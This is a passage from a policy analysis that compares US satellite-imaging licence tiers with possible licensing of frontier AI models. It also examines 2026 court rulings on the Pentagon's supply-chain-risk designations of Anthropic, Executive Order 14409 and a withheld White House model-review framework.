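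The Office of Space Commerce publishes the thresholds between tiers, and its *Tier Categorization* says it will update them at least quarterly. Companies can send the office evidence of what competitors sell. A satellite moves to a lower tier when foreign competition catches up, but it does not move back if the foreign competitor goes out of business. Only a change that the licensee requests can raise a satellite's tier.

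### From a satellite application to an appeal

The government estimates that an application for an imaging satellite licence takes about 25 hours to prepare, according to PolicyRisk's *Easier Permits for Private Space Cameras Launched*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), Commerce has seven days to decide whether the application is complete, seven more to assign a tier, and 60 days from the finding of completeness to grant or refuse the licence. If Commerce misses that last deadline, the applicant can ask for the licence, and Commerce must grant it within three days unless the two sides agree on more time or Commerce has "specific, credible evidence" that the applicant will break the rules.

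That is also the only ground for refusal. NOAA states that Commerce cannot deny a licence because of what the satellite can do or a risk to national security. Officials worried about a new satellite have to address their concerns through licence conditions.

For Tier 3, the Defense and State departments have 21 days to propose temporary conditions. Commerce must aim for the least restrictive version and consider, among other things, whether the risk is "specific and compelling" and whether the government could deal with it some other way, but it has to accept the two departments' conclusions on these points as final. The time limit on conditions probably protects companies more than this test does. A condition can last one year from the time the government first gets usable images, with two extensions of a year each. The Secretary of Defense or State must personally request any further extension.

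If a new kind of satellite can see something the army wants to hide, the army has up to three years before the expiry date to find another way of hiding it. By then a foreign company may well have the same capability. Commerce also gave up the power to add conditions to a licence it has already issued, which investors had particularly disliked.

A satellite company has 21 days to appeal a refusal, a license condition, its assigned tier or a deadline that the Commerce Department missed. It must show that the decision was arbitrary, unlawful or clearly wrong on the facts. A hearing officer takes evidence and makes a recommendation, the Secretary of Commerce decides, and a court can review the result under the Administrative Procedure Act. A licensee could argue that Commerce skipped a required step, but it cannot appeal the military reasoning behind a condition, including the Pentagon's assessment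 of the danger.

The first set of Tier 3 conditions reached the three-year limit on July 19, 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*, the changes ended all temporary conditions on one common type of radar satellite and let operators image all but 1% of the Earth's surface in some other modes. The Secretary of Defense kept a few conditions and must justify them again each year. Over the same three years, the average time to issue a licence fell from 48 days to 14.

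This is good evidence that expiry dates work, because the Pentagon had to justify each condition again and mostly did not. It is a weaker example of transparency. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Commerce gave no detailed list of the conditions it had removed, because it writes them separately for each company. A bill on Congress.wiki would require the department to report every condition to Congress and to list licences by tier, with the reasons.

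### Crisis limits, and the request that replaced them

In a crisis, Commerce can order Tier 2 and Tier 3 operators to stop collecting or distributing certain images, a power the industry calls shutter control. The Secretary of Defense or State must personally make this decision and identify the interest at risk. Under the departments' agreement on procedure, limits should cover the smallest area for the shortest time, and officials should consider milder measures such as delaying or blurring the images. If the Commerce Secretary objects, the limits still take effect, but the White House has seven working days to try to settle the disagreement.

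The government appears not to have used this power in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. On March 9 the Californian company Planet Labs began delaying images of Iran, the Gulf states and nearby bases by 14 days. On April 4 it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely (Shakil 2026, Reuters, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The company said in an email quoted by The Jerusalem Post that the government had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily". Vantor, another large American provider, also restricted some images but said the government had not contacted it. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) reported that Washington had urged restraint but issued no direct orders.

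The government may have made a request instead of issuing an order because an order would not have bound the companies. Airbus was selling images of the same war from Europe, and an American satellite with that kind of foreign competitor belongs in Tier 1, which is exempt from crisis limits. The government may also have preferred a request because it needs no cabinet secretary's signature or stated reason. A request can still be hard to refuse, because American intelligence agencies are major customers of both Planet and Vantor.

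Planet lifted the restriction by early July, after nearly four months, according to SatNews (2026). Meanwhile, Airbus kept supplying news organisations with images, and a Chinese company, MizarVision, kept posting pictures of American forces. The theory behind Tier 1 held up fairly well, since withholding American images could not hide the war. The restriction did make the war harder to follow for journalists and aid workers, at least those who depended on Planet.

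Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026) argues that governments should put such limits in licences or formal orders rather than leave them to companies. The Iran case supports this. Commerce had given up its formal power over many satellites, for good reasons, and officials then got a similar result through a request that had no published limits and that nobody could appeal. The same kind of request led OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. If Congress restricts the government's power over models, it should expect officials to ask for what they can no longer order. They can do so more fairly, as in 2001, when the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to commercial images of Afghanistan, so the company was at least paid (KeepTrack, 2026).

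### A model in the satellite tiers

Suppose an American developer has trained a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a Chinese laboratory already sells access to an equally good one. The developer applies for a licence under rules copied from the satellite regime. The regulator confirms within seven days that the application is complete and within fourteen that the model belongs in Tier 1. The developer gets its licence by day 67, or by day 70 if the regulator misses its deadline and has no evidence against the company.

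The regulator could not refuse a license on the ground that the model is dangerous, require a filter on hacking requests, or suspend the model during a war. The reasoning is that an attacker who couldn't use the American model would use the Chinese one. The regulator could still inspect the developer's systems and require a report within a week of any serious malfunction.

If the only comparable model came from another American company, both would be in Tier 2. The government could restrict them temporarily, and it would make sense to restrict both, since attackers would otherwise switch to the unrestricted one. If no comparable model existed, the new one would be in Tier 3. The Pentagon could then require, for example, that only approved defenders use its hacking abilities for a year while everyone else repairs their software. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily when it limited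 Mythos to selected partners in April.

Fable 5's tier in June is harder to determine, but a regulator following the satellite rules would more likely have chosen Tier 3 than Tier 1, and could then have imposed conditions for a year. The satellite test compares everything a system can do at its best, and Fable 5 without its filters is Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. This is some evidence for Tier 1, which would have ruled out the June order, but a few shared vulnerabilities do not show that Kimi K2.7 was a substitute for Mythos 5.

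The tiers would also have odd effects on competition. The leading company would face the strictest conditions and would benefit when a foreign rival caught up. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, so it would probably not count as "available", and a second developer with an equally capable model would also start in Tier 3. Similarly, in satellite licensing, if a temporary condition keeps one company's images off the market, the next company with the same capability can't cite them as evidence that such images are available.

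### How far the comparisons hold

Foreign availability is fairly easy to show for an image. An analyst can buy a foreign image, measure its resolution and compare it with an American one. Congress, for instance, bars American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those already on the market. The limit was 2 metres in 2018 and fell to 0.4 metres in 2020, after evidence that foreign companies sold images that sharp.

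A model has no single measurement like this. Its score depends on how hard the testers try, so a developer who wants a lower tier could put extra effort into testing a foreign model, and an official who wants a higher tier could test it carelessly. Open-weight models are the easiest to compare, because the regulator can download them and nobody can withdraw them afterwards. A hosted foreign model might change or disappear a month after the comparison.

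The quantity of foreign supply also matters more for hosted models than for satellite images, because once a company has sold a picture of an airfield, more copies of it add little. Under an older version of the foreign-availability test, found in the export regulations, foreign supply must also be large enough to make the American control ineffective. That version is probably better for hosted models, since a foreign laboratory that is short of chips may match an American model's abilities but serve only a fraction as many users.

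The reactor comparison has different weaknesses. The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, and each takes years to build and is licensed for decades, so even a long review is short by comparison. An AI developer may replace its best model within months. Models also have no equivalent of the 2,200°F limit for reactors, which is measurable and backed by an accepted calculation. The early history of reactors suggests that a regulator can start without such limits and develop them in public. But the Atomic Energy Commission had nearly two decades to do this, while few reactors were running and none could be copied as a model can.

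Still, the NRC's approach fits some dangers much better than the satellite rules do. An image does harm only through the people who use it, so it makes sense to ask what those people could get elsewhere. A reactor can do harm by failing, and an identical reactor abroad does not make it any safer. Frontier models can arguably do harm in both ways. Of the dangers on Amodei's list, cyberattack is the one where a regulator could most sensibly take foreign models into account. But if the danger is that developers lose control of a model, a Chinese model with the same flaw is no reason to approve an American one.

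## What courts examine: the ruling on Anthropic's supply-chain designation

No court ruled on the June export order, so two lawsuits about military purchasing are the best guide to how American judges would treat a security measure against an AI developer. In March 2026, Anthropic challenged two Pentagon designations that labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On August 27, a federal judge in San Francisco threw out one designation on nearly every ground Anthropic had raised. Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other. The courts had much the same facts but applied different statutes and differed in how far they were willing to question the government's explanation.

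### Three actions and a four-page memorandum

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

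Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed three government actions against Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this would have stopped an airline that flies troops from using Claude to answer customers' emails. On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems.

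The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He dated it March 2, after both posts. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company added new data. He wrote that a manageable business dispute had become an "unacceptable national security threat" because Anthropic insisted on its terms, wanted a say in operations, and had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

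Anthropic answered in sworn statements that it cannot see prompts, alter a Claude model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. To replace the model, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence against these statements. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

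### Retaliation for speech

A company claiming retaliation under the First Amendment has to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

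The government argued that Anthropic was merely negotiating a contract. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been arguing in essays and interviews about how far any government should use AI for surveillance and weapons, which is a matter of public concern. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others. Lin relied mostly on officials' own writing as evidence of motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum cited the company's statements to the press as a reason the risk had grown.

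The government's best reply was that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 gives this some support, since it depended on whether the company accepted the term. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the press reported the dispute. She also pointed out that government lawyers now said Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation. That inference is a little strained, because Hegseth had told the company that signing would prevent it.

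The breadth of the measures is better evidence of a wish to punish. A ban covering every agency and a boycott by every military contractor went far beyond what a disagreement over one contract term required. And on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech by its own employees and contractors, because it must run its offices. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, since ordering other companies to boycott Anthropic was regulation rather than purchasing. She added that the government would have lost under that test too. Suspending a model's licence is clearly regulation, so a developer challenging a suspension should get the stricter test.

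It would probably have a harder time proving motive, though. Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written the justification, which few officials do. If he had posted nothing, and Michael had kept to the technical risks, Lin would have had much less evidence of motive.

### Notice and a chance to respond

For its due-process claim, Anthropic first had to show a loss of liberty or property. Lin found a loss of liberty under the "stigma-plus" test, which requires both damage to reputation and the loss of a legal right. She relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some government contracts. Anthropic had likewise lost the right to compete for federal work, and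 the government had officially branded it an adversary. Anthropic did not have to show that it was entitled to any particular contract.

This could help a developer whose model the government suspends. If officials publicly call the model a danger to national security and forbid its sale, the developer suffers both the stigma and a legal loss. A quiet refusal of a first licence would not carry that stigma.

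Anthropic had no chance to respond before any of the three actions, and it learned the reasoning behind the designation only after it sued. The government said Anthropic could have asked for reconsideration afterwards. That is enough when advance notice would defeat the purpose of the action, for example by letting a suspected terrorist group move its money before a freeze. Lin found no such urgency. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it had time to raise its concerns with Anthropic first. The government also had no need for secrecy, since it filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

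A hearing would also have been useful. The main fear in the memorandum, that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a battle, rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could easily have corrected.

### The statutory definition and the missing steps

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an "unwanted function" to it, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts. Congress passed the provision because it feared that suppliers might slip malicious code into military networks, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. The government argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, but never explained why anyone should expect that. If stubbornness in negotiations made a supplier an adversary, the Secretary could exclude any company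 he found difficult to deal with.

The Pentagon also skipped steps that the law required. Hegseth had to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees asserting that no such measures were available, but did not discuss any. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

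The government conceded these errors but called them harmless. Judges overlook a procedural mistake only if it clearly made no difference, and Lin could not assume that. Another official might have decided differently, and Congress might have objected if Hegseth had given it the information he was supposed to.

### Reasons written afterwards

Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious. Judges normally presume that an agency's stated reason is its real one, but in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court refused to accept a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. In Anthropic's case, Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael supplied the reasons on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The government pointed out that an official may start with a preference, but in the precedent it cited, the agency had spent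 six weeks reconsidering the question.

The reasons changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he submitted another statement that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from future versions. Lin admitted Michael's "very close" email into evidence, although it was outside the administrative record, because the record already contained strong signs of bad faith. She said she would have ruled the same way without it.

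The government agreed that no statute authorised Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic, but argued that a court could not review it because it was only a social media post and he could not have meant it literally. Lin held that a cabinet secretary who announces a settled position and demands immediate compliance has made a final decision, wherever he announces it. Otherwise an agency could escape review by ignoring every formality. The ruling may not help a company that receives only a request, as OpenAI did about GPT-5.6, because a request has no obvious legal consequences.

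### Section 558, a failed claim and the remedies

Section 558 of the APA prohibits agencies from imposing a sanction or issuing an order unless the law authorises it. The President is not an "agency" under the Act, so Anthropic brought its claim under this section against the agencies that had obeyed his post. The agencies said they were doing "internal IT housekeeping". Lin found that nine of them, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had issued unlawful orders, most of them within hours or days of the post. The claim failed against five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision.

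Anthropic lost its claim that the President had acted entirely outside his powers. It had mentioned four purchasing statutes only in passing, and the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The loss mattered little because Anthropic's other claims succeeded.

The usual remedy under the APA is vacatur, which cancels the agency's decision. The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because Hesai had shown only procedural errors, while Anthropic had shown that the designation itself was unlawful. The government also could not name any harm from the preliminary injunction that had blocked all three actions since March.

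Lin decided that Anthropic also needed a permanent injunction because cancelling the Pentagon's decisions would not stop other agencies from following the President's post. She denied the government a seven-day pause. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, describe the ruling as a final judgment, issued with a separate order on relief. The Pentagon can still stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means, as Lin had also said in her March injunction, which the Department of Energy has posted.

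### The other designation, before the D.C. Circuit

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company can challenge an exclusion under that Act only in the D.C. Circuit and within 60 days. Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that the 2018 Act normally gives the company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, while section 3252 gives it neither. Hegseth skipped the notice by claiming urgency.

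On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026) and found its questions "novel and difficult" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). But the United States was at war with Iran, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict.

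The court did not formally decide whether the designation was lawful when it refused a temporary stay, and it sped up the case. The decision still came more than six months after Anthropic filed its petition. A developer might replace its best model in that time, so if the government suspended a model, the ruling on a temporary stay could matter more than the final judgment.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested the military had reason to worry even without a kill switch, because "the model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer said the Pentagon had to act too quickly to use a milder measure, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer that distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

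In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25 by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 Act defines supply-chain risk more broadly than section 3252 does, covering the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

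The lack of a back door did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot use old versions forever. This reasonably answers the technical argument, but the same reasoning applies to every AI company. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

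Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The trade association CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

### Where the two rulings conflict

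The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, since the definitions differ. That difference explains why one designation could be set aside while the other remained in place, but not the disagreement over the Constitution.

On speech, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin had considered the same explanation and rejected it. The rulings differ partly because she was also judging the two social media posts, which were openly hostile and much broader than any purchasing decision. But she also found the section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth made that designation on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

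On the issue of notice, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to act fast. It also held that any mistake in notifying Anthropic was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its materials on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. Anthropic complained that it should have heard about that refusal sooner (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

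Lin's view of notice is more convincing. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency too urgent for a letter beforehand. Hegseth had also publicly declared that "This decision is final", so reversing it when he reconsidered it in June would have meant admitting he had been wrong. An official who has not yet committed himself is more likely to listen. If a failed request for reconsideration always cures the lack of earlier notice, agencies have little reason to give notice before acting.

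Both disputes may continue. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After the August judgment, Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight it. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 for a rehearing, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

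The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with Lin's ruling is another reason for the full court to hear the case.

For now, Anthropic has beaten one designation and remains subject to the other. Michael was right to insist after Lin's ruling that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", a statement reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

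### Why an export order is harder to challenge

Anthropic could make most of these arguments only because Congress had left the Pentagon's decisions open to review. For export controls, ECRA's exemption from the APA (50 U.S.C. § 4821) rules out or narrows most of those arguments. The exemption also covers section 558 of the APA.

| Ground | Result before Judge Lin | Against an export order under ECRA |
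|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Won | Available |
| No notice or hearing | Won | Available as a due-process claim |
| Outside the statutory definition | Won | Only for a plain breach of a specific prohibition |
| Skipped procedural steps | Won | Only for a plain breach of a specific prohibition |
| Arbitrary or contrived reasons | Won | Not available, though a false reason can be evidence of retaliation |
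| Section 558 | Won against nine agencies | Not available |
| Action beyond the President's powers | Lost | Available, but equally difficult |

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) showed how little court review the exemption leaves. In 2020, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a yarn maker in Xinjiang, China, because it believed the company used forced labour. The company denied this and argued that ECRA did not allow Commerce to restrict exports to a firm over human rights.

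Because the APA did not apply, the company had to argue that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. The court described three conditions for such a claim. Congress must not have expressly ruled out all review, there must be no other way to get review, and the agency must have plainly exceeded its powers by violating a clear, specific and mandatory prohibition. An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough. Changji Esquel failed on the last condition because ECRA lets Commerce list foreign companies that threaten American foreign policy, and the Act's statement of policy mentions human rights. The court was not deciding whether the company had used forced labour.

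Lin's finding on the definition of supply-chain risk would probably fail this test. Section 3252 does not specifically forbid the Pentagon from designating a company that negotiates openly. Lin relied on her interpretation of words like "adversary" and "subvert", and two appeals court judges read similar words differently. If Hegseth had been acting under ECRA, a court might have upheld the designation even if it thought he was wrong.

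An American developer can still bring constitutional claims, such as retaliation or lack of due process. Section 4821 mentions only the APA, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to prevent courts from hearing constitutional claims. A foreign company with no presence in the United States, however, generally has no due-process rights. As Lin noted, a court hearing constitutional claims is not confined to the administrative record, so a developer may be able to use officials' emails and sworn statements.

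ECRA requires a full hearing before the Bureau of Industry and Security imposes a civil penalty, but a developer would have to defy the export order to get that hearing. Very few executives would try this, since a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

### How much deference, and which clauses

There are serious reasons to trust officials. Besides the usual ones of secrecy and expertise, some dangers require action before a court can hold a hearing. And if a judge wrongly allows a dangerous system to stay in use, people may die, while a company that wrongly loses a contract can usually recover.

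None of this helped the government much in San Francisco. The Pentagon was in no hurry to remove Claude, and it had no secrets to protect in a record that it filed publicly. The official who assessed the risk misunderstood how the product worked. He dropped his most alarming claim 15 days after Anthropic sued, once he had to defend it under oath against people who understood the technology. Lin owed deference to an expert judgment, but she had little sign that anyone had made one. She would very likely have deferred if the Pentagon had produced evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model.

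The government's strongest remaining argument concerned subcontractors. If the Pentagon merely stops buying Claude, its contractors might still build it into what they sell. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as a reason for a "clean break". The argument would have been much stronger if the Pentagon had made it in March, but Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it. Lin also noted that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

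In a licensing statute for models, Congress would first have to specify that the APA's review provisions apply to refusals, suspensions and changes to a licence. But a right to sue is not enough. The 2018 Act lets the D.C. Circuit set aside an exclusion that is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record, and Anthropic still lost, largely because the Act defines the risk so broadly. Congress would also need to define the danger that justifies a restriction, and specify whether a developer's honest refusal of a government demand can ever count as such a danger.

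The statute should also require written findings before an order is issued. An official who is not negotiating with the developer should write them, and they should include why a milder measure would not work. The developer should receive notice before the order unless the official identifies a specific emergency, and a failed request for reconsideration should not excuse a lack of notice. The court needs the power to suspend or cancel an order, and a short deadline for deciding whether to suspend it. Without that deadline, a developer could win its case only after the model had lost most of its commercial value.

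## What the public, the applicant and the judge are allowed to see

Judge Lin could criticize the Pentagon's reasons in detail because the government had filed its whole record in public. Security agencies usually disclose less. In the summer of 2026 the White House completed a framework for reviewing frontier models and refused to publish it. In other fields, people have lost licences because of evidence they never saw. American law gives the public a right to request government documents, with broad exceptions. A company facing a restriction has a stronger claim to see them under due process, and a judge can usually see everything.

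### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after rejecting a draft that would have given the government 90 days with each new model. He was concerned that the longer period would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order mostly addresses the danger of models that can find and exploit software flaws.

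It directs security agencies to build a classified set of tests of hacking ability (a benchmark) and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Fortune (2026) reported that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that developers will probably have to ask the government whether their models are covered, because the benchmark is classified.

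The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before supplying it to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service gives the example of companies that run critical infrastructure, presumably so that a power company can repair its software before attackers get the same tool. The developer and the government choose these partners together, but the order has no criteria for the choice, which is also a problem of fairness between companies.

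The 30 days end when the model goes to the partners. The order appears to set no limit on how long it can stay with them, so the general public could wait much longer than 30 days. It is also unclear what happens if the agencies have not finished by day 30, or if they disagree with the developer about a fix. The developer can formally go ahead, but the Brennan Center notes that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they do.

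The order also has a disclaimer, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is a very small concession, because a mandatory system would have needed a statute and, as Just Security observes, the order invokes none. The disclaimer also does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

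A developer that disagrees with the NSA's determination has few options, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) attributes to the classified record and the lack of a defined standard. The programme's voluntary design probably limits those options further, because courts review decisions that have legal consequences, and being "covered" officially has none.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before the framework existed. OpenAI showed officials the model's capabilities and its launch plans. At their request, it began the launch on June 26 with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). OpenAI also said it did not want such arrangements to become permanent, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The administration cleared the broad launch on July 8.

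The twelve-day delay was short and may have been justified, but officials never told the public what worried them about the model, what they tested, or what had changed by July 8. Because OpenAI had agreed to a request, there was also no order for anyone to challenge. Tech Policy Press points out that the episode left undefined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension, and what happens when time runs out. It recommends a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model by default.

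### The framework the White House withheld

On August 3, the White House announced it had completed the framework on time. An official told Axios that the administration would not publish it, explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through the final text with a group of companies the next day.

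Most of what is publicly known about the text comes from people briefed on it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. The government must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Officials from several offices take part in the review.

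The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it expressly does not restrict them after release. Read literally, this would let a developer avoid review by publishing its weights, the one form of release that nobody can reverse. It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

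Secrecy may discourage companies from joining a voluntary programme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

Several senators wrote to the administration in August asking for information about the framework. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for it to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats were still asking a month later (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

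A lawsuit produced the most information. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that litigates over executive power, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on August 7 and sued on September 1. One of the four agencies soon released 132 pages. The AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly all of them were redacted and that he learned little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

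The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. It did have to supply an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises what the index contains:

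| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; cyber information-sharing law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 27 emails and a Commerce Department letter to AI laboratories, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; cyber information-sharing law; confidential business information |

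The emails and the letter list trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government says it drew the names from customer lists the laboratories submitted, which suggests that laboratories propose customers and officials approve them. The earliest record dates from the day before GPT-5.6's limited release, so this was probably happening before the framework was finished. A White House official had denied that the government approves releases. The denial could still be literally true, since approving early users is different from approving a release, but the government was more involved than the official implied.

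Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework. The only such record the government listed was the draft order, written nine days before the president signed the final version. By November 6, the White House had not published the framework, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether it had to do so.

### Secret law and the Freedom of Information Act

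American lawyers call rules that an agency applies but does not publish "secret law". One objection is that people should know the rules that affect them. The practical objection is that, as Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) puts it, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify", and a company excluded from the programme cannot find out why.

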